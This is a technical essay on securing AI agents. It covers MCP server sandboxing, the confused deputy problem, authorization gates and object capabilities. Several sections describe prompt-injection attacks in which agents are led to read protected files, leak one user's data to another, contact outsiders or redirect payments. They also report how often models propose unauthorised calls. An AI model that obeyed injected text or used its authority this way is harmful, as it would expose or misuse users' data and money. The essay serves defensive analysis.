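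Since version 1.97, VS Code has asked users whether they trust a publisher the first time they install an extension from that publisher. Trusting an extension also means trusting the publishers of any extensions it depends on, and VS Code automatically trusts the publishers of extensions that were already installed. Users can also stop code in an unfamiliar project folder from running without their approval, and organisations can restrict which extensions their staff may install. These controls affect whether an extension or a project's code runs at all, but the documentation describes no way to give one running extension fewer rights than another.

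Microsoft relies heavily on screening instead. Its extension store scans each new release for malware, runs it in an isolated virtual machine to observe its behaviour, and removes extensions that prove malicious. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of the extensions it collected. Not all of these were necessarily malicious, and the study predates VS Code's publisher prompt. Screening cannot help much with agents, however, since even a legitimate agent may do something harmful because of text it has read.

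### Local MCP servers

An MCP server on a remote machine can use only what the user sends it and what its credentials allow, but many servers run on the user's own computer. The host app usually starts a local server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (*stdio*). The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recommends stdio servers for tools that need direct access to the system.

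Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the host app and a stdio server may run with equivalent privileges, and that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants a server to have fewer rights must arrange that separately. Broad access makes sense for a server that manages files across the disk, but a server that converts currencies gets the same access by default. On a Mac, the server may also get the host app's privacy permissions if macOS treats the app as the server's responsible process.

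Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* raised the concern that apps with one-click installation could run a server's startup command before the user had seen it. The protocol's security guidance now requires these apps to show the full command, warn that it runs code on the user's system, and wait for approval, but it only recommends a sandbox. A user who reads the command learns which program will start, but not which files it will open.

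*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that a server's capabilities can often change after approval without another prompt. It adds that the protocol itself offers no way to isolate services from one another, and advises organisations to isolate each tool with the operating system's security features.

VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes a sandbox that lets a user restrict one local stdio server on macOS or Linux without restricting the others. The user lists the folders the server may write to and the internet domains it may contact. For read access, the user instead lists the locations the server may *not* read. If the user in the two-agent example gave the test fixer's server write access to the code folder but forgot to block the tax folder, the server could apparently still read the tax documents.

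By default, VS Code asks for approval before an agent calls an MCP tool, but it automatically approves calls to sandboxed servers. This means fewer prompts, but also no second safeguard if a sandbox rule is carelessly written. Sandboxing is also missing from the portable configuration format that works with GitHub's Copilot agent, according to VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers*.

Docker's sandbox for agents, like the Codex sandbox, does not cover local stdio servers. Docker's *MCP gateway* warns that these servers run on the host computer and can access its files and network. An agent that cannot open the tax folder with its own commands might therefore still be able to read it through a server.

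A host app can also run servers that the user set up in another app. VS Code reuses the MCP settings of GitHub's command-line agent by default, and it can import those of Claude Desktop if the user allows it. A server that the user set up for Claude Desktop may then also run under VS Code with the editor's access, because a server's permissions depend on which app starts it.

### Agent runtimes and the OpenClaw study

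OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs continuously on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. It first appeared in November 2025 and quickly became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. It needs access to local files, a shell and credentials for the user's online accounts to be useful. People extend it with *skills*, which are written instructions for a job, sometimes with programs included. Its harness, usually called an *agent runtime*, waits for messages and scheduled events, so it also serves as the host app.

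In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw reimplements OpenClaw with security as a priority, Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container that isolates it from the rest of the computer. The researchers excluded coding agents, which they considered more tightly controlled. They compared the parts of an agent with those of an operating system, as follows.

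| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Untrusted source of requests |
| Agent runtime | Kernel | Controls access to resources |
| Tools | System calls | Ways to request an operation |
| Skills | Programs | Units that someone can install and use |
| Model's context | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk storage | Permanent storage |
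| Message gateway | Network | Communication with the outside |
| Timed tasks | Scheduler | Decides what runs when |

A kernel has more privilege than the programs that make requests of it, so a program that an attacker controls still cannot skip the kernel's file check. In all four agents, however, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, so manipulated input can affect the software that is supposed to enforce the limit. Some of the agents' rules were instructions to the model in ordinary language, which later text could override. NemoClaw is a partial exception because its container, which is outside the agent, also restricts file access. The finding about privilege levels therefore presumably applies within the container.

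The team installed each agent in a virtual machine and restored the machine to a clean saved state before every run. They monitored files and network activity from inside the Linux kernel, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account of what it had done. They ran 16 scenarios up to three times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked once, so the results show which attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

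| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Sandboxing made a clear difference in five scenarios that tested whether an attacker could reach protected files, settings or secrets outside the agent's workspace. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each blocked four, and Nanobot blocked all five, although the researchers had to switch on its sandbox first. IronClaw's low total is partly because it lacks features that four of the attacks required.

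The sandboxes did little to protect users of a shared agent from one another. All four agents disclosed one user's information to another, and all four could be made to message outsiders even though they were designed only to reply. A container such as NemoClaw's separates the agent from the computer, but all the users' conversations are inside it. The operating system cannot keep those conversations apart because the runtime serves every user under one identity.

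The choice of model mattered more in some agents than in others. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the attacks unchanged with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, but six of the seven still worked against IronClaw. The IronClaw results support the researchers' case for protections that do not depend on the model. Still, a more careful model can prevent a good deal of harm, as it did in OpenClaw, though the researchers suspect that more effort would have overcome some of its refusals.

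They recommend giving each tool call only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs, instead of a context that all tools share. Each skill would declare its permissions, and the runtime would enforce them at every call. A weather skill, for example, would have no access to email. Tools would have fixed, verified identities so that nobody could quietly replace one. Network limits would cover every channel, including chat and shell commands. Tools could not rewrite the logs. Permission requests would be specific and easy to understand, to reduce careless approvals.

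Many of these protections already exist in at least one of the four agents, and Pirch and colleagues believe that combining them would improve security without new research. That seems right for sandboxes and network limits. But combining them would not stop one user's information from reaching another, because none of the four agents was designed to isolate the contexts in which its models work.

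## The confused deputy: how a trusted program misuses its own authority

In the shared agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, one user's information reached another through a runtime that was entitled to read both users' information. Security researchers call such a program a *confused deputy*, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to act for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes, with some details changed, an event in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

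### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes in their code.

Tymshare had adapted the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. The compiler wrote these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a *home files licence*, which let it write to any file in the directory where it was stored. SYSX also contained BILL, which held the company's billing information.

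One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The system opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

Every permission check worked correctly. The customer had the right to run the compiler and to choose where its output went, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. But the system never checked whether the *customer* had the right to write to BILL.

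Hardy found a problem with every version of the obvious fix, which is to have the compiler inspect the file name. If the compiler refused names in other directories, customers could not send output where they legitimately wanted it. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory had not been named when the programmers wrote the code, and some people with access to it might have good reason to send output there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the company added another.

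The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to check every case in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right fix would not have been clear.

### The name and the authority

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence. It needed the licence only for the statistics. It should have used the customer's authority for debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority the operating system should apply.

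| File the compiler opens | Who chose the file | Authority that should apply | Authority that allowed the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAT | The compiler's programmers | The compiler's licence | The compiler's licence |
| A file in the customer's own directory | The customer | The customer's | The customer's |
| BILL | The customer | The customer's | The compiler's licence |

In the last row, one party supplied the name and another supplied the authority. This is a hazard of ambient authority, because anyone who can influence the name can direct how the program uses its authority.

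Tymshare first added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler choose between its two authorities. If the compiler chose the customer's authority before writing debugging output, a request to open BILL would fail. This dealt with the original case, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with 14 "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down. He preferred capabilities, which combine the name of a file with the right to use it.

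### Android apps that lend their permissions

Smartphones attach permissions to each app instead of giving every program the user's full access, so a game without permission to use the camera can't use it directly. But apps also send each other messages, and an app that has a permission may use it in response to a message from an app the user never gave that permission. Felt, Wang and colleagues named this problem in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011) and identified it as a special case of the confused deputy.

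The team examined 872 Android apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They considered an app at risk if it had significant permissions and a part that could run in the background and be contacted by any other app. Of the 872 apps, 320 (37%) met this description, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

An app at risk is not necessarily vulnerable, so the researchers looked more closely at the core apps. They built a tool to find routes through each app's code from a public entry point to a protected operation, and then tested the routes. They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in five apps. The phone's Settings app, for instance, would turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a message from an app that had no permission to change them. Those messages were meant to come from Settings' own buttons,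 but it accepted them from any app. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the vulnerabilities. The core apps probably had more, because the tool could not follow some kinds of code. The study doesn't show how many of the other 309 apps at risk were vulnerable.

Felt and colleagues did not want a defence that relied on app developers, who suffer little when another app misuses theirs. They proposed *IPC Inspection*, named after inter-process communication, the exchange of messages between programs. When a requesting app *R* sends a message to a deputy *D*, the operating system reduces the deputy's permissions to those that both apps have:

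P<sub>t</sub>(D) = P<sub>t−1</sub>(D) ∩ P<sub>t−1</sub>(R)

Here P<sub>t</sub>(D) is the set of permissions the deputy has at time *t*. The rule also applies to chains of requests, so if a third app prompted the requester's message, the deputy keeps only the permissions all three share. To avoid disrupting the user, the system normally starts a separate copy of the deputy for each request, so the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions.

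The researchers built the mechanism into Android, where it blocked all the attacks they had found. It also caused problems for legitimate apps. Beer Cloud, which found bars serving a particular beer, used a separate barcode scanner app to identify bottles. Under the new rule, Beer Cloud would have needed camera permission itself, though it never operated the camera. In a random sample of 20 apps, 11 either made requests like this to other apps or deliberately accepted them, so their developers might have had to make small changes.

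IPC Inspection makes an exception for replies, so an app that asks another for information keeps all its permissions when the answer arrives. Without this exception, Beer Cloud would have lost access to the user's location after every scan, because the scanner lacked that access, and Beer Cloud could not have found nearby bars. The researchers recognised that a malicious reply could mislead the receiving app, but thought this uncommon. It is the usual problem for AI agents, which generally receive injected text in reply to their own requests for a page or file.

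### When the deputy is an agent

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for an agent to be a confused deputy. They write the permissions in a system as a set *R* of pairs, each stating that one party may access another party or resource. An agent that accesses a target at a user's request is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

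An agent can have access to resources that its user does not. In one example, an employee asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it wrongly uses its own permissions instead of the employee's.

This condition fits agents that serve several people or have special credentials of their own. It rarely fits an agent working on local files on a personal computer, because that agent normally has the same access as the user. When injected text leads the test fixer to open the tax documents, both the user and the agent are allowed to read them. By the strict definition, nothing is wrong with the permissions, but the user never wanted the agent to open those files.

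Siu and colleagues treat this variant separately, as indirect prompt injection. Their definition requires that the agent follow an instruction from an unauthenticated source, such as a web page or an email, and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, using the recipe's oven temperature is not indirect prompt injection, even though the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source, because it serves the user's task.

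*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy more broadly, to include this variant: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This definition seems closer to Hardy's diagnosis. The person who wrote the injected text is in the position of Tymshare's customer, because they chose a target they had no right to. If that person replaces the user in the formula, the condition is true again.

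Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Siu and colleagues describe an agent ordering ingredients for dinner that finds an instruction on a recipe site to pay with a particular card. Paying serves the user's task, but only the user should choose the card, so they count this as a violation. Yet their combined formula allows an agent to follow an outside instruction whenever the action serves the task, so it seems to permit the payment. A rule for which outside text an agent may follow also has to specify which decisions that text may affect.

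The form closest to the Android case involves two agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it to act on its behalf, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. The paper argues that language models are especially prone to this because their developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

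*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can verify which program is calling, but it can't detect that an email prompted the call. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tries to prevent this by attaching a purpose to each permission that an agent passes on.

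### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Hardy's compiler both received the file name and used its authority to open the file. In an agent, the harness can check each call the model proposes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether widely available agent software does so.

He distinguishes offering a tool from authorising a call. A developer offers an agent a tool by putting it on the list that the model receives. Authorising a call means deciding whether that call, with its specific values, is permissible now. A shop's agent may need a refund tool, but that doesn't settle whether it should send £900 to an unverified account. Mellafe Zuvic calls controlling which tools an agent gets "capability gating". *Capability* here means something the agent can do, not an unforgeable reference of the kind Hardy recommended.

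Software can also check that a call has the right form, such as a number in the amount field, but an attacker's account number can pass this check just as a supplier's can.

Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for a check that runs by default before any tool acts, follows fixed rules, examines the values in the call and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three products let developers control which tools an agent receives, but none had such a check.

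LangChain finds the tool that the model named, usually checks the form of the input, and runs the tool. Developers can add human approval, but it isn't on by default. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but records no security event. Stripe's toolkit limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but within those limits it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine the software on Stripe's servers, which may make further checks.

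These products leave the decision to developers, as their makers acknowledge to some extent. In its security policy, LangChain tells developers to limit permissions to what the application needs, for example with read-only credentials. In *Restricted API keys*, Stripe recommends keys that give an agent only the permissions the developer assigns. Such a key can block all refunds, but if it permits refunds, it doesn't limit the agent to proper ones. Microsoft's Agent Framework was not part of the audit, but Microsoft warns developers that by default an agent built with it calls all its tools without the user's approval, and recommends requiring approval for high-risk tools. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says default settings lag behind research and cites as evidence an audit of three frameworks that had the same result.

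Which tools an agent gets still matters. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, where filtering the available tools reduced successful attacks by 88%. Mellafe Zuvic's point applies to the tools that remain because the task needs them.

His proposed remedy, *ScopeGate*, is a program between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if the call passes these checks, and treats any error as a refusal:

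1. The tool must appear in the policy.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on an approved list.
3. Any sum of money must be a valid number within a set limit.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the operation, which makes it harder for a repeated call to have a repeated effect.

The policy must come from people or trusted records, never from the model's output. An injected instruction can then change the account number in a proposed call but not the list of approved accounts. If the model could add to that list, the same instruction could also get the new account approved.

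In one demonstration, a fixed model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an unapproved account. LangChain's ordinary route allowed the change in a simulated payment system, while ScopeGate blocked the same call. The other tests had similar results.

| Test | Calls examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared set of unauthorised calls | 48 | All denied |
| 40 rounds with an attacking model that received ScopeGate's reasons for refusal | 29 unauthorised calls | All denied |
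| Payment agent using the regional model Latam-GPT | 10 unauthorised calls | All denied |
| Legitimate calls by two other models | 10 | All allowed |

In the 40 rounds, the attacking model also produced nine malformed outputs and two legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. The prepared set exposed a bug in an earlier version, which had accepted an invalid amount of money. Mellafe Zuvic fixed the bug.

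He also reports a companion test of how often 27 models propose unauthorised calls. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. The software blocked any real effect, so these rates measure attempts, not successful attacks. He gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and some flagship models also had high rates.

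The audit's main finding is easy to verify, because anyone can read the same versions of the code. The ScopeGate results are much weaker evidence, because one researcher designed the control, wrote the attacks and judged the outcome, and the payments were simulated. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to measure wrongful refusals reliably. A system that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about one time in nine. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that his results hold only for the attacks he tried, and calls for wider testing by others.

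Such a policy is also limited in what it can express. A shop's managers can list approved accounts and set a maximum refund in advance, but a refund below the maximum to a genuine customer who isn't owed one would pass every check. A policy for a coding agent is harder to write, because it may be difficult to list the right files and commands before the work begins.

### What changes when the deputy interprets language

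A compiler follows fixed code, so once Tymshare's compiler selected the customer's authority before opening the debugging file, a request for BILL would fail every time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies three ways an agent differs from the classical case. Its decisions depend on a prompt and involve chance, its authority comes through a chain of people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or message instead of as an explicit command.

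In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, identified only as David C, draws a pessimistic conclusion from the first of these differences. SQL injection is an older attack in which text that someone enters on a website alters a command to its database. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model cannot keep the two apart in this way, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises organisations to limit the damage from prompt injection instead of expecting to prevent it entirely.

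An agent's ability to interpret language can occasionally help too. The compiler could not have noticed that BILL was an odd place for debugging output, but a model might notice and refuse, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did when Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but argues that training cannot replace a check outside the model. A model that usually refuses may still comply, and its refusal leaves no record of which rule it applied.

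The difference also affects how much Hardy's remedy can achieve. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk offered what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. It requires that, for every protected item, the attacker either cannot affect the final value or could have written that value directly, without a deputy.

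Their definition covers two kinds of attack. In the compiler case, the attacker told the deputy *which* file to write to. In other cases, the deputy already has the right file and the attacker influences *what* it writes there, as when a web server copies a visitor's harmful text into a database. Rajani and colleagues proved, for a small formal language, that capabilities prevent the first kind but not, in general, the second. An agent is exposed to both. Even if the test fixer could open only the code folder, injected text might still lead it to make a bad change to the code.

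To prevent both kinds, Rajani and colleagues track the origin of every value and how outside data affects the program's choices. This works in their formal language, but it would be very restrictive for an agent. Anything in the model's context might affect its next action, so after the agent reads one web page, a strict system would have to treat every later action as influenced by that page. A more precise system would need to identify which text led to an action. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem, for which existing methods give only rough answers.

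Some outside influence is also legitimate. Tymshare's customers were supposed to affect their bills, for example by compiling longer programs. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark such influence as acceptable. Agents would need this exception constantly, because people use them to read material and act on it.

David C recommends a simpler rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This resembles IPC Inspection without the exception for replies, and it has the drawback that Felt and colleagues wanted to avoid. The rule suits an agent that summarises emails from strangers, because that agent doesn't need access to payments. But if the test fixer lost its right to edit code whenever it read a stranger's documentation, it couldn't do much of its work.

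Switching hats doesn't work well for agents either. A model could state with each call whose authority it means to use, but the text that misled it about the call could also mislead it about the authority. The harness or the operating system would have to choose the authority using information the model cannot change.

Both can do so because they are still ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. If the test fixer and everything it starts have no access to the tax folder, the kernel will refuse to open it for them, whether the request resulted from a stranger's text or the model's own mistake.

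## Object capabilities: granting access by handing over a reference

Hardy's preferred remedy for the confused deputy was to give programs *capabilities* instead of letting them open files by name. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A program's access then depends on the references it holds, whichever user it runs as. If the test fixer held only a reference to the code folder, injected text could still mention the tax folder, but the test fixer could not open it.

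### The first capability lists

*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical operating system for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of stored data, and stated what the computation could do with it, for instance only read it or also write to it. Programs referred to an object by the position of its entry in the list. If a program used a position that had no entry, or tried to write with an entry that allowed only reading, the system suspended the process and alerted the computation that had set it up.

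Debugging was one of the main uses Dennis and Van Horn had in mind for capabilities. A debugger needs access to all of a programmer's work, but it has to run a program that probably contains mistakes. Their design let the debugger run that program as a separate computation and give it selected entries from the debugger's own capability list, with fewer rights if necessary. The debugger could grant only access it already had, and it could later erase entries from the program's list. A terminal that starts an agent is in much the same position, except that on today's systems the agent gets nearly all of the terminal's access by default.

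### Four ways to get a reference

In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) developed the idea into a general theory of how programs can cooperate without fully trusting each other. He started from object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from objects. These are units of code and data that send each other messages, and an object needs a reference to another object to send it one. In the *object-capability* model, objects can affect one another only through these messages. They can't forge a reference from a number or leave data in a shared variable for others to find. An object can be as large as a running program or as small as one file.

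Under these rules, a program can get a reference to the tax folder in only four ways:

1. It had the reference when the system started.
2. It created the folder.
3. The program that started it had the reference and passed it on at launch.
4. Another program, with references to both the folder and this program, sent it the reference in a message.

You can find the most a program could ever reach by following the references. If no chain of references links the test fixer to the tax folder, the test fixer can't open it, even if it learns the folder's name. This holds whatever the model decides to do, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. But the guarantee requires an operating system or programming language that enforces the rules without exceptions, so it fails on a system that opens files by name for any program the user runs.

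### The compiler with an open file

Ordinary Unix systems already support both styles. Miller compares two commands for copying a file. `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs the authority to open any file the user might name. `cat` can do the same job without opening any files. The user still types two names, but the shell opens the files and gives `cat` two file descriptors, one for reading and one for writing. `cat` needs no other file access, but it still gets the user's full access, like any program the user starts.

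Tymshare's compiler worked like `cp`. If it had worked like `cat`, Tymshare would have given it a reference to STAT, the statistics file, and no licence for the rest of the directory. The customer's shell would have opened the file for debugging output with the customer's own authority and passed the open file to the compiler. The compiler would then have written statistics through the first reference and debugging output through the second.

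Suppose the customer asks for the output to go to BILL. The shell tries to open BILL before it involves the compiler, and the system refuses because the customer has no right to write there. The shell then has no open file to pass on. If the customer sends the compiler the name BILL as text, the compiler can't use it to open the file. Its programmers therefore don't need a list of forbidden names, which Hardy could never get right. A member of the billing staff who is allowed to write to BILL can send output there without any special rule.

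*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) considers a slightly harder version in which the compiler must write to BILL itself to record charges. The compiler holds a reference to BILL for recording charges and receives a separate reference from the customer for debugging output. The customer still can't direct output to BILL, but a careless programmer could write the debugging output through the wrong reference. The paper compares this to a person with a ring of keys, who loses the benefit of having separate keys by trying every one at a locked door. A careful program therefore notes what each reference is for when it arrives. A compiler can do this reliably because its code is fixed, whereas an agent chooses which reference to use anew at every call.

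### Attenuation and revocation

*Attenuation* means deriving a weaker grant from a stronger one, never the reverse. If a reference carries a set of rights R, anyone who holds it can derive another with rights R′, provided that

R′ ⊆ R

A user who can read and change the code folder could give a reviewing agent a read-only reference to it. The agent could then pass a subagent a read-only reference to one file, but neither could use its reference to gain the right to make changes.

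The operating system can enforce this by storing the rights with each reference and rejecting any request for more rights. For finer conditions, a programmer can put an intermediary between the holder and the resource to pass on only some requests. The intermediary might let the tax sorter rename files but not delete them, or open only files from one year.

*Revocation*, taking access back, is harder, because an ordinary object reference gives permanent access and only its holder can discard it. Redell published a solution in 1974, which Miller calls the caretaker pattern. Before the terminal gives the tax sorter access, it creates a forwarder and a switch. The tax sorter gets a reference to the forwarder, which passes its requests to the folder, and the terminal keeps the switch. When the terminal turns the switch off, the forwarder stops passing requests on, so the tax sorter's reference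 becomes useless. If the tax sorter gave a copy to a subagent, the subagent loses access at the same moment, even if the terminal has no record of the copy.

In this simple version, if the tax sorter asks the forwarder to open a document and gets back a direct reference to it, the sorter can keep using the document after the terminal turns off access to the folder. Miller's stronger version, the *membrane*, wraps every reference that passes through in either direction, and one switch disables them all. No version can take back information the agent has already read or undo a change it has made.

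### Can access control lists do the same?

Capabilities remained rare on ordinary computers, partly because many researchers thought that access control lists gave the same protection or that capabilities had serious flaws. The argument that the two are equivalent rests on a table that Lampson described in 1971. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for a resource, and each cell holds the permitted operations. An access control list stores one column and a capability list stores one row, so a full set of either seems to contain the same information. Miller, Yee and Shapiro report, with his permission, that the security researcher David Wagner believed the two were equivalent until one of them persuaded him otherwise.

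Their objection is that the table describes one moment, while the two kinds of system have different rules for changing it. They identify several properties that follow from those rules, and Unix file descriptors do surprisingly well in their comparison.

| Property | Unix and Windows file permissions | Unix file descriptors | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a resource always conveys the right to use it | No | Yes | Yes |
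| Programs can create new holders of rights as they run | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program must select the authority it uses | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intermediary can stand in for a resource | No | Yes, as a pipe | Yes |
| One program needs access to another to pass it a right | No | Yes, though an access control list governs that access | Yes |

The first row shows the firmest difference. An access control list is stored with the file, so a program has to identify the file separately, normally by name. That separation let Tymshare's customer supply the name while the compiler supplied the authority.

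The second row matters a good deal for agents, but it is a weaker argument against access control lists in principle. A list has to name everyone it admits, and the names are hard to keep current if the parties appear and disappear every few seconds. Administrators therefore use accounts, which change rarely. Lampson's own description allowed individual processes to have separate rights, and Miller and colleagues say only that they knew of no access control list that worked this way. A system that created a temporary account for each agent would remove much of this disadvantage.

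Critics also argued that capabilities spread too easily. In 1984, Boebert described two programs, only one of which is cleared to read secret files. The uncleared program has a reference that lets it write to a public file, and it stores that reference in the file. The cleared program reads the reference and can then use it to copy secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can store references wherever they can store data. Most capability systems store references separately from data, so the cleared program can read the file's text but can't get a working reference from it.

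"Capability Myths Demolished" concedes that Boebert's argument holds if a capability is just a string of bits that anyone can copy. Many of the credentials that agents use today are such strings. An agent that can read an API key can put it in an email, and whoever receives the email can use the key. To get the benefits of capabilities, a harness therefore has to hold the key and let the model request operations without seeing it.

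Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten objected more broadly in 1997 that two programs able to exchange references can share their rights without the system's approval, so every program that receives a right must be trustworthy enough to protect it. The system's designer can prevent this sharing by withholding the connection between the two programs, but only if they don't need to communicate. If they must cooperate, access control lists don't prevent sharing either, because a program with access can always carry out requests for one without it.

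Chander, Dean and Mitchell concluded in 2001 that revoking an unforgeable reference was infeasible, whereas a file's owner can simply delete an entry from its access control list. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, answer that such proofs consider only the arrangement of access rights and leave out the behaviour of programs such as the caretaker, which forwards requests from the holder to the resource. They are right that revocation is possible, but someone has to set up the caretaker before granting access, a step that access control lists don't require.

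The list also shows in one place who has access to a file. Miller warns that it can mislead because it omits anyone who reaches the file through an intermediary, which happens on ordinary Unix systems too. A user who wants to know which agents can open the tax folder would probably still prefer an incomplete list to none.

### Powerboxes and Polaris

A *powerbox* gives a program only the files it needs, and avoids most permission prompts by treating the user's choice of a file as permission to use it. When the user clicks Open in a word processor, a separate, trusted program that can see all the user's files shows the file dialog. The word processor gets access to only the document the user picks, and can edit it.

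Miller describes an experimental desktop called CapDesk that treated double-clicking and dragging files in the same way. He regarded a web browser built for it as a proof of concept, and outside reviewers found many vulnerabilities in the work. The trusted program also needs all of the user's authority to hand out parts of it, so a fault in that program exposes everything the user can access.

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard brought the approach to Windows XP with Polaris, which changed neither Windows nor the applications. Polaris ran each protected application in its own restricted user account. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder the restricted account could use, started a program to keep the copy and the original in sync, and opened the copy in Excel. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but could not read the user's other documents.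 Access to the original ended when the syncing program stopped, so no permission was left behind even after a crash.

Every application also got standing access to the program files, libraries and fonts it needed each time it ran, without needing the user's approval.

The evidence for Polaris comes from a pilot with no comparison group. Fifteen people at Hewlett-Packard Labs, ten elsewhere in the company and some outsiders used an early version starting in June 2005. The developers reported that it protected several users when viruses ran, and that people who always browsed with it found little or no spyware. They also installed it on an executive's computer and told the executive only after several days of use without trouble. This is decent evidence that people can work normally with very narrow file permissions, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks Polaris would stop.

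Some software didn't work under it, including many games and the encryption program PGP, and it didn't work well with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets. The test version released in June 2006 did not restrict the network, so a virus could still send the open document to someone else. An agent confined in this way could also send out the document it had open.

Polaris also complicates the dispute over access control lists, because it used them, along with Windows accounts, to achieve much of what Miller wanted. It could run two copies of one browser in separate accounts, one for a company's internal sites and one for the internet. The test fixer and the tax sorter could be separated in the same way. This approach required a lot of copying and synchronising, which a system built around references would not need.

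### User-driven access control and portals

In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues extended the powerbox idea from files to devices and other data, under the name *user-driven access control*. The system supplies buttons that apps can place in their own windows. When the user presses a camera button, the system takes a picture and gives it to the app, without a separate permission prompt. The system must prevent the app from disguising the button or pressing it for the user.

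File dialogs of this kind are now common. On a Mac, an app can get access to a document because the user picked it in a dialog, which the Eclectic Light Company describes as intent. On Linux, *desktop portals* run outside an app's sandbox, show the dialog, and give the app the chosen file. Their routine use shows that the method suits applications in which a person opens one document at a time, but agents usually open files without anyone choosing them.

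### Capsicum

Polaris worked around an unmodified operating system, while Capsicum changed the kernel of FreeBSD, a free Unix system. *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017), by one of Capsicum's designers, argues that traditional systems protect users from each other, but today's users often need finer control, such as sharing a single contact or letting someone else manage one calendar.

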